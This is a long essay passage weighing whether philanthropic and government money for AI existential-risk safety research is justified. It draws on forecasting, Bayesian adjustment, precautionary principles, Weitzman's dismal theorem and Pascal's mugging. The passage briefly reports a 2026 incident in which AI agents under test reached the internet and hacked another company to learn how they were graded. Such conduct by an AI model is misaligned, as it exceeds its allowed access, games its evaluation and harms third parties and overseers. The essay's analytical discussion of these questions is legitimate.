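That same spring, Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical technology. No one knew at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels what would follow, and he thinks it is good that people went ahead. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He uses "safe uncertainty fallacy" to mean reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine".

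If an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching the Earth, Alexander argues, nobody would know what to expect, and nobody would find this reassuring. He then tries to construct a better argument for Cowen and rejects three candidates. The first is that things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so the estimated chance should start out low. Alexander objects that this depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, but on his telling, each time a more intelligent human species has appeared, it has wiped out its predecessor. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but by that reasoning anyone could lower the estimate by thinking of more outcomes. The third is that a possibility without proof should be given a probability of zero. Some doctors reasoned this way when they dismissed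 the possibility that the new coronavirus spread between people before anyone had studied it.

Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and says that society should take the plunge, though he doesn't quite say that it will be fine. Part of his case is ordinary evidence. Earlier technologies did turn out well on the whole, and he may be right that people who argue about the future for a long time become too pessimistic, since destruction is easier to describe than a world that works. These are reasons for a lower estimate, and one can dispute them on their merits. He commits the fallacy when he calls extinction "distant". If nobody can foresee these futures, Cowen can't know that extinction is distant, and he gives no number to show what he means.

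Alexander makes a similar mistake in the other direction when he says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. Someone who knows nothing about AI would then give 50 per cent to "AI kills everyone with a virus" and another 50 per cent to "AI kills everyone in some other way", which makes extinction certain. His own estimate of 33 per cent comes from thinking about the subject at length, not from this rule. Ignorance is a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly sure of either doom or safety.

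Cowen has since endorsed a claim about the medium term. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, the host Ryan Bourne lists him among the hundreds who signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. But the statement is about wealth and jobs, and doesn't answer Cowen's question about extinction.

### Frequencies, theories and guesses

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument against numerical estimates of the risk. They hold that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by citing past frequencies, using a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

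Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the frequency of accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which is good enough for their business. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A theory can replace frequencies when the system is simple enough, as with asteroids. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computation an AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if this is right, it only helps predict when AGI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

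That leaves judgement, and a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate can still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no track record can show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine a forecaster F who always reports the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. F and G forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for F to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than G.

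These figures are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, which makes luck matter far more than the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about a hundred thousand events are enough under either rule. If they forecast only events with a true probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand are enough. So skill at judging rare events can be measured in principle. But nobody has a record of a thousand settled questions about AI disasters, and skill at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies might not carry over to AI.

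Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these probabilities to justify restrictions on AI development. They argue that a government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and that people don't have to accept a guess as a reason. They still favour policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers, so their argument mostly doesn't apply to a philanthropist's grant.

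One reader pointed out that if the probabilities are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. They also discuss only the reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as that AI safety attracts people who already fear AI. They justify this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. That seems fair for a ban, but people who fund safety research with their own money aren't restricting anyone.

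Funders need to know how much their spending would change the risk, but it is unclear what AI risk without any safety effort would mean. For asteroids, the baseline is the risk if people do nothing, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that obey them. Two people who both estimate the risk at 10 per cent may therefore have assumed very different amounts of this work.

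Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed some of their views, though mostly on other points. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they made reducing uncertainty a policy goal but still gave no probabilities. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now call for investment in methods of controlling more capable agents, in turning existing methods into usable tools, and in getting companies to adopt them. They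 think extra money for control is likely to achieve more than extra money for alignment. They based these recommendations on the incident and the known techniques that would have prevented it, without estimating the chance of extinction.

### Pulling weak estimates towards a prior

Funders who do use a guess must decide how much weight to give it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later of Open Philanthropy, proposed a method in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who multiply a few rough guesses and give to whichever option scores highest. Some argued that any imaginable chance of saving humanity must beat every other use of money.

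One of his examples is a website that ranks beers. The site adds ten imaginary reviews at the average score, 3.66, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The average serves as a prior, meaning the score one would expect before seeing any reviews of that beer.

For grants, Karnofsky describes both the prior and the error in the estimate by normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and someone estimates the value at x with an error whose standard deviation is e, the adjusted value is

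(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

A Bayesian adjustment averages the prior mean and the new estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so a rough estimate has little effect. Suppose grants are typically worth 1 unit, with a standard deviation of 1, and an enthusiast estimates that a particular grant is worth 1,000, with an error of 1,000. The adjusted value is (1 + 0.001)/(1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001, so the estimate adds only a thousandth of a unit. A larger estimate has even less effect if its error grows with it. With a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and an error equal to the estimate X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1.

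This depends heavily on the shape of the prior. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that one should adjust estimates, but objected that the right prior is sometimes neither normal nor log-normal (normal on a scale of orders of magnitude). With Karnofsky's normal prior, a grant worth 1,000 lies 999 standard deviations above the mean, so the formula treats it as practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. Research may not be like that. Suppose instead that 999 grants in 1,000 follow the same normal prior and one in 1,000 is worth exactly 1,000 units. Before anyone makes an estimate, the average grant is then worth about 2 units. Someone now estimates a grant at 1,000, with various degrees of error:

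| Error in the estimate | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, one grant in 1,000 exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 1.004 | 8.3 |
| 300 | 1.01 | 205 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1,000 |

A very rough estimate barely matters under either prior, so Karnofsky's warning still holds in the case he cared most about. But moderately good evidence, with an error of 300, is nearly useless under the normal prior and decisive under the other, where it implies about a one in five chance that the grant is exceptional. No one has data on how many AI safety grants are exceptional, and the prior is open to dispute even for health charities. Another commenter, David Barry, started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved, which he took to be among the best 5 per cent. If charities differ in cost-effectiveness by four orders of magnitude, the typical one saves a life for about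 $4,500. If they differ by only one, it does so for about $260.

A funder who picks the most promising of many proposals needs such a correction even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the proposal that looks best is usually one whose value somebody has overestimated. If ten proposals are all worth nothing and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5.

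Some people would go further and exclude guesses altogether. In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of AI risk arguments asks for results that have survived wider scrutiny and replication, and compares ad-hoc forecasting models to the spreadsheets local politicians use to justify railways. A commenter replied that doing nothing is also a decision, and that one should shrink uncertain estimates heavily instead of treating them as no evidence. AI safety may then rank above or below global health. The critic answered that the alternative is to fund a cause with better evidence, not to do nothing. That is true, but better evidence that the other cause works doesn't show that it does more good.

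### How forecasters have done

The most elaborate attempt to collect judgements about extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor give their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

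| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models, especially for what would happen after someone built powerful AI.

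Surveys reach more people but require less thought from each. In the survey that Jones cited, AI researchers' median answer was 10 per cent when they were asked about catastrophe from people failing to control AI, but 5 per cent when they were asked about catastrophe from AI in general. The general risk includes the specific one, so its estimate should have been at least as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the reversal still suggests that many of them had no settled estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, and that averaging cannot remove a bias most respondents share.

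Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 yet, but we can check forecasts of AI's abilities made by some of the same kinds of people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. It reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October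 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The record was better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. On Cybench, a test of hacking, the forecast was 20 points too low. Many of the later misses happened because progress sped up after 2024 and forecasters didn't expect the faster trend to last. Because these misses share a cause, they are weaker evidence of bad judgement than the same number of independent misses would be.

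The superforecasters' record on AI abilities weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that forecasting specialists deserve more trust here than AI experts, but it doesn't show that superforecasters were too optimistic about extinction. A forecast of extinction combines the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone, and the record on abilities is relevant only to the first. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by multiplying a 40 per cent chance that such AI arrives by 2100 by a 0.95 per cent chance that it then causes extinction. Learning that the AI is certain to arrive would raise the estimate to 0.95 per cent, still less than a third of the experts' median. Todd's results also give a reason not to infer too much from abilities, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though AI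 had become much more capable than they predicted.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

If the evidence does not show whether 0.38 or 3 per cent is the better estimate, a funder could use an imprecise probability instead of choosing one. An imprecise probability is a set of numbers, such as everything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, that a person cannot reasonably narrow down further. One option is clearly better than another if it has the higher expected value for every number in the set. If each option has the higher expected value for some of the numbers, the method cannot rank them without an additional rule.

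This is enough for some decisions. The $10 billion for AI safety has to lower the decade's risk by one in 50,000 to pay for itself at the government's prices, and by one in 2,500 to match the best health charities. The table shows each of these reductions as a share of the risk.

| Risk of catastrophe over the decade | Share to remove, government's prices | Share to remove, to match the best charities |
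|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | impossible |
| 0.1% | 2% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

A government official who is confident that $10 billion would remove at least 2 per cent of the risk can approve the money without deciding where the risk lies between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The disagreement between forecasters does matter to a philanthropist with the same confidence in the research, because funding it does more good than giving to the charities if the risk is 10 per cent, but less if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

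A common additional rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. If safety research might achieve nothing, this rule favours keeping the money, because the worst case with funding is a catastrophe and a wasted $10 billion. A range that includes the possibility of research making things worse also rules out a verdict in favour of funding it, however high the risk.

Another approach is to assign probabilities within the range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates carries the uncertainty about each step in a chain of events through to the final result. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6 per cent, and he finds it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3 per cent. He warns that averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. They can mislead someone who wants to know how large the risk probably is. If there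 is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent, the average is 2.09 per cent, about twenty times the more likely value. But a funder who must decide now, and whose money would remove the same share of the risk in both cases, should use the average, because most of the expected deaths come from the less likely case. Karnofsky would object, because he holds in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* that a less reliable expected value deserves less weight even after one has tried to adjust it.

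The spread can also be used to estimate the value of learning more. Suppose an official expects that $10 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk. At the average risk of 2.09 per cent, this spending easily passes the government's test. But if the risk is really 0.1 per cent, the benefit is only $5 billion, and half the money is wasted. Finding out the true risk beforehand would save $4.5 billion on average. A study is unlikely to settle the question so clearly, but even a 1 in 100 chance of doing so would be worth $45 million, nine times what METR wanted for a year of one of its main lines of work.

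## Whether precaution is enough when probabilities are tiny or unknown

A funder who cannot estimate the risk may look for a rule that doesn't need an estimate. The best known is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy and which people often sum up as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces its appeal partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and got it too late to prevent much of the damage.

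### The weak form

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle, agreeing that where damage could be serious or irreversible, lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers this version a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty and organised interests take advantage of them. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem.

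Anyone who accepts the weak form cannot reject AI safety spending merely because no theory of the risk exists, but they can still reject it because it doesn't work. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, and judging cost-effectiveness requires some idea of how much risk a measure removes. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. That makes research one of the easiest responses to defend, but he presumably means research into whether the harm is real. METR's evaluations fit that description better than a search for remedies does.

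Google DeepMind's safety plan is a current example of weak precaution. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare safeguards against severe harm before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would make it possible, because they cannot wait for the harm to happen. Shah and colleagues concentrate on risks where they can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise, rather than on every risk they can imagine. They plan for systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave new dangers from superintelligence to later work.

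This choice relies on a rough prediction about how AI develops. Shah and colleagues expect abilities to grow without large jumps as computing power and research effort increase, which would let them test each safeguard on slightly stronger models and find its faults in time. They think they would very likely miss some major problem if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete. The sudden change in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is a mild warning, although indexes of general capability showed no matching jump.

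### The strong form

Supporters of stronger versions want to require action, not just remove an excuse for inaction. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. A European conference on the seas went further, declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety should stop an activity. Sunstein defines the strong form as requiring regulation whenever health, safety or the environment might be at risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

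He objects that the strong form of the principle rules out every option. It forbids continuing to develop AI, because that might cause a catastrophe, and it forbids stopping, because that might prevent new medicines that would have saved lives. It also forbids safety research, because a method that makes models more obedient also makes them more useful and may speed up their development.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They notice losses more than missed gains, and new dangers more than familiar ones. A supporter could reasonably reply that extinction is far worse than the other harms. But that reply requires comparing the sizes of harms and eventually their probabilities, which the strong form of the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

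### Gardiner's conditions for acting on the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to defend the precautionary principle by limiting the cases it covers. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, which is too cautious in general. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15.

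Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner (2004) argues that climate change plausibly meets them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the fuller list that he gave in 2006. One should act on the worst case when:

- nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
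- the other options have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threat is realistic.

Estimates of AI risk are insecure, since the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. The threat is realistic by a modest standard, because researchers have repeatedly made well-behaved models misbehave in ways the models had not been trained to, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Nobody has observed the later steps towards a catastrophe.

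Whether safety spending means giving up only small gains depends on who pays. Gardiner suggested that 2 per cent of world output might be a small loss compared with a climate catastrophe, and $10 billion for AI safety is about 0.03 per cent of a year's American GDP. But it would be odd to tell a philanthropist that the loss is small, because at $5,000 a life, the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would save 360,000 people if the best health charities could absorb it.

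The condition about unacceptable outcomes is the hardest to meet. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but the cautious option must also guarantee something better. Insurance, Gardiner's everyday example, does guarantee this, but a research grant guarantees nothing. Never building advanced AI would guarantee safety from it, but no philanthropist can choose that, and people who expect AI to cure diseases would care a great deal about losing that benefit. So even if one accepts Gardiner's conditions, they don't justify funding safety research. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the conditions themselves, arguing that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule does.

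Another rule that needs no probabilities gives the opposite result. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink there. He counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
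|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst figure in the table, −17, comes from adding iron acetate. The minimax regret rule compares each result with the best one in the same column. Adding iron acetate is at most 5 worse than doing nothing, but doing nothing can be 7 worse than adding it, so this rule favours adding it.

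Safety research may work, may be unnecessary or may be useless. If it costs C and success would prevent a loss of L, minimax regret favours funding it whenever L is more than twice C. When L is human extinction, this condition is far too easy to meet. Any $10 billion scheme passes if someone can describe circumstances in which it alone saves the world, because the rule doesn't depend on how likely those circumstances are.

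Caution can also use probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates pessimism about unclear probabilities from a general policy of giving worse outcomes more weight, even when the probabilities are clear. Sunstein seems to have the general policy in mind when he writes that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The expected number of deaths is only one. Someone who follows this policy can value research that makes extinction less likely without ruling it out, and may pay more for it than the expected number of lives saved would justify. But they still need to know how much the research lowers the probability of extinction.

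### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argued that ignorance about extreme outcomes is itself a reason to pay more to avoid them. He held that, other things being equal, the more speculative a tiny probability of disaster is, the less reason there is to ignore it.

He starts by supposing that the growth of consumption over the next two centuries follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that economists know its average and standard deviation (its spread) exactly. An outcome five standard deviations below average then has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If they know the average but have to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, they must allow for the possibility that it is larger than their estimate. The normal distribution is then replaced by a Student-t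 distribution, and an outcome five estimated standard deviations below average has a probability of about 1 in 3,700. The Student-t distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse.

Weitzman then asks how much people would give up today for one extra unit of consumption that they are certain to have in the future. The answer is

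β · E[exp(−ηY)]

Here Y is the growth of consumption on a logarithmic scale, η measures how much people dislike risk, β discounts the future, and E is the average over all possible futures. The extra unit is worth most in the futures where people are poorest. As Y becomes more negative, the exponential term grows faster than the probability shrinks, because the probability in a fat tail falls only as a power of Y. The average is so dominated by these futures that it is infinite, however many observations the economists have. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

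He didn't conclude that people should pay an infinite amount. He put a floor under consumption, below which everyone dies, and set its level using λ, the value of survival as a multiple of present consumption. When η is 2, his assumptions imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate a probability q of the end of life is

qλ / (1 + qλ)

With λ at 1,000 and q at 0.5 per cent, that is 83 per cent of consumption, the figure Weitzman reports. With λ at 100, about what studies of individual lives suggest, it is 33 per cent. The danger is the same in both cases, and nobody knows which λ is right for a whole civilisation.

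Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, though he thought climate change was the most serious. The theorem fits AI less well. For climate change, he could start from 22 published studies of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, but AI risk has no comparable quantity whose spread anyone could estimate. Also, if the only question is whether humanity dies out, the loss has a fixed size, so the expected loss depends only on the average probability, and uncertainty about that probability doesn't increase it.

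Other economists traced the infinite result to Weitzman's assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that the result requires either a very fat tail or extreme aversion to risk, and also harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. On such assumptions, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, found that the result is no longer infinite if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, and that a thin tail can then justify paying more than a fat one.

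Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem includes no policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, their probability may make no difference to what people should do. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, answered that the theorem can be extended to policies that change the probability of extreme warming without guaranteeing to prevent it. He accepted the objection to Weitzman's way of valuing catastrophe, but thought it led to a harder question. Even if each person would pay only a limited amount to avoid disaster, a society that adds up their preferences may value the disaster as infinitely bad, because its most risk-averse members can dominate the total.

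Nordhaus's point about policy matters more for AI safety. Ignorance about the danger may raise the value of a remedy that works, but it doesn't make any particular remedy more likely to work.

### Pascal's mugging and the single grant

Nordhaus's asteroid resembles a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a magical reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to give handing over the wallet a positive expected value. Critics of AI safety spending say donors are falling for the same trick, because extinction is so bad that any chance of preventing it seems worth the money.

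The probability of a catastrophe is not tiny on most estimates. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 260. The probability that one grant makes the difference is much smaller, and the charge has to be about that. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent, it threatens 8 billion people, and a $10 million grant removes one part in 100,000 of it. The chance that the grant prevents the catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.00001, or 1 in 2 million. Multiplying by 8 billion gives 4,000 lives in expectation, at $2,500 each. The result changes in proportion to the share of the risk that the grant removes:

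| Share of the risk removed | Chance that the grant prevents the catastrophe | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 million | 40 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 400 million | 1 in 8 billion | 1 | $10 million |

A grant that reduces the risk by one part in 100,000 is twice as good as the best health charities, but one that reduces it by one part in ten million is only a fiftieth as good. This differs from Pascal's mugging, where the mugger can raise his offer whenever Pascal lowers the probability. The number of people alive is fixed, so a grant that reduces the risk too little will do less good than the health charities.

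One way to choose between the fractions is to consider how much risk the whole field would have to remove. Ten years of spending at the 2026 rate would come to $18 billion, enough for 1,800 grants of $10 million. For the average grant to remove one part in 100,000 of the risk, the field would have to remove 1.8 per cent of it. That seems modest for a decade's research, but nobody has measured how much risk the research removes, and the next grant may be worse than average if funders have already funded the best proposals.

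Models of the whole problem don't narrow the range much. Jones's curve implies that the next $10 million would reduce the total risk by about one part in 9 million. The model for problems of unknown difficulty implies a reduction of about one part in 11,000, under the same assumption about the effect of spending a year's GDP.

A funder can estimate the fraction better by breaking it into steps. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a method that works on current models, a leading company has a 1 in 10 chance of adopting it when it would not otherwise have had anything as good, and the adopted method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Multiplied together, these chances give 1 in 100,000. Within a few years, a funder can check the first two estimates against the record of past grants. The third is a guess about systems that nobody has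 built, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If it is really 1 in 100,000, the cost per life rises from $2,500 to $250,000.

### Treating very small probabilities as zero

Some people would refuse to act on a 1 in 2 million chance even if the expected value of acting were high. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, because someone who always maximises expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death.

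Such a rule needs a threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk he thought such men did not worry about. A donor who used Buffon's threshold would ignore the $10 million grant. But 1,800 grants of the same quality would together have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, well above the threshold. If every donor applied the rule to their own grant, nobody would fund a programme that they would all support as a whole. Drivers who followed the rule would not bother with a seat belt either, since the chance of a fatal crash on any one journey is far below 1 in 10,000. A threshold of 1 in a quadrillion would avoid these results and still exclude the mugger, but it would no longer be a reason to reject the grant.

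Even a very low threshold has a drawback. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. Each further exchange again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

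Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It recommends giving up something certain for a minute chance of something enormous, it lets a person refuse an enormously better reward because of a very slight extra risk, or it allows the last ticket to be no better than the first even though each is better than the one before. Monton's rule avoids the devil's final ticket, but only by stopping the exchanges when the next one looks just as good as all the others.

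In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson describes a donor who can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to speculative physics research with a tiny chance of doing an astronomical amount of good. He argues that funding the research is better if the possible good is large enough. He points out that people who deny this may have to let their choice depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which no donation can affect.

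These puzzles matter for AI safety mainly when donors count future generations. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 more lives. If there is a 5 per cent risk of losing them all, a $10 million grant that removes only one 100-billionth of that risk saves 5,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. By this reasoning, almost any grant beats the best health charities, however weak the evidence that it will work, so the comparison with Pascal's mugger is fair in this case.

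## The argument that without a theory the money cannot be aimed

A grant can lower the risk only if the research applies to the kind of system that turns out to be dangerous. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, and in the long discussion under that post, argued that nobody knows what kind of system this will be. Yarrow Bouchard is a writer with a long involvement in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Many of its members give AI risk a high priority, and she thinks they have accepted poor evidence for doing so. Her argument against their spending runs roughly like this:

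- Nobody knows how an AGI would work, and many theories of intelligence remain possible.
- A safety method designed for one kind of system may be useless for another, or even harmful.
- Nobody has good grounds for choosing between the theories.
- Money spent on making one kind of AGI safe is therefore a guess, and money spent on finding out which theory is right is ordinary basic science.

In one comment, Bouchard counts at least five proposed routes to AGI and suspects that Coefficient Giving's grants are relevant to at most one of them. She adds that the true number of possible routes could be a thousand, a million or infinite. She accepts that the grants may be useful for other purposes, such as stopping a chatbot from giving risky medical advice.

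### A collapsing universe, the Tao Te Ching and alien probes

Bouchard imagines a funder with $10 billion who fears that the universe might suddenly end for reasons in fundamental physics, and who suspects that people could prevent it. The funder needs to know whether the danger is real, how soon it might come and what would help. All of this depends on which theory of physics is true, and physicists disagree. String theory alone has about half a dozen versions, with 10^500 or more variations in total, and some physicists think the approach is mistaken. She concludes that the $10 billion would go to the physics research that other people already fund, and that calling it protection against an existential risk would add nothing.

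Physicists have answered part of this question without settling the theory. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle accelerator could set off such a collapse. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been colliding at far higher energies for billions of years without causing one. Their argument cost almost nothing to produce and doesn't depend on which version of string theory is true. It doesn't rule out a collapse that starts by itself, which is Bouchard's case, but it covers the part of the danger that people could have caused.

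The analogy with physics is also weak because companies choose what kind of AI to build, while nobody chooses the laws of physics. A funder who wants to know which systems will be powerful in five years doesn't need the correct theory of intelligence and would learn more from what the companies are spending their money on. At present, nearly all of them are spending it on large neural networks.

In a later essay, *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, Bouchard imagines asking for $100,000 to study how ideas in the Tao Te Ching, the ancient Chinese classic, could reduce the risk from AGI. She could say that the grant might save the world. But anyone who gave her the money would be acting on a specific belief about the Tao Te Ching as well as on precaution. She is right, and minimax regret is a poor guide to grants for the same reason. However, her objection applies to projects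 with no evidence behind them, and some safety projects have a little. *Emergent Misalignment*, for example, showed that changing the request in the training examples removed the misbehaviour.

Her third example is the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb, who, by Bouchard's account, sees a 30 to 40 per cent chance that alien probes have entered the solar system and threaten civilisation. Even at 1 per cent, she says, the reasoning behind AI safety spending would justify some investment in defences. One commenter objected that the physics of space travel makes an invasion very improbable. She disagreed, arguing that a craft travelling at 0.05 per cent of the speed of light, a little slower than NASA's fastest probe, could cross the galaxy in 200 million years. She added that life on a planet that formed 10 per cent earlier than the Earth could be 450 million years ahead of us.

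She wins that exchange, since the physics alone doesn't exclude probes. But unlike probes, AI models are available for anyone to examine, and researchers can compare this year's models with last year's.

### What Bouchard would fund

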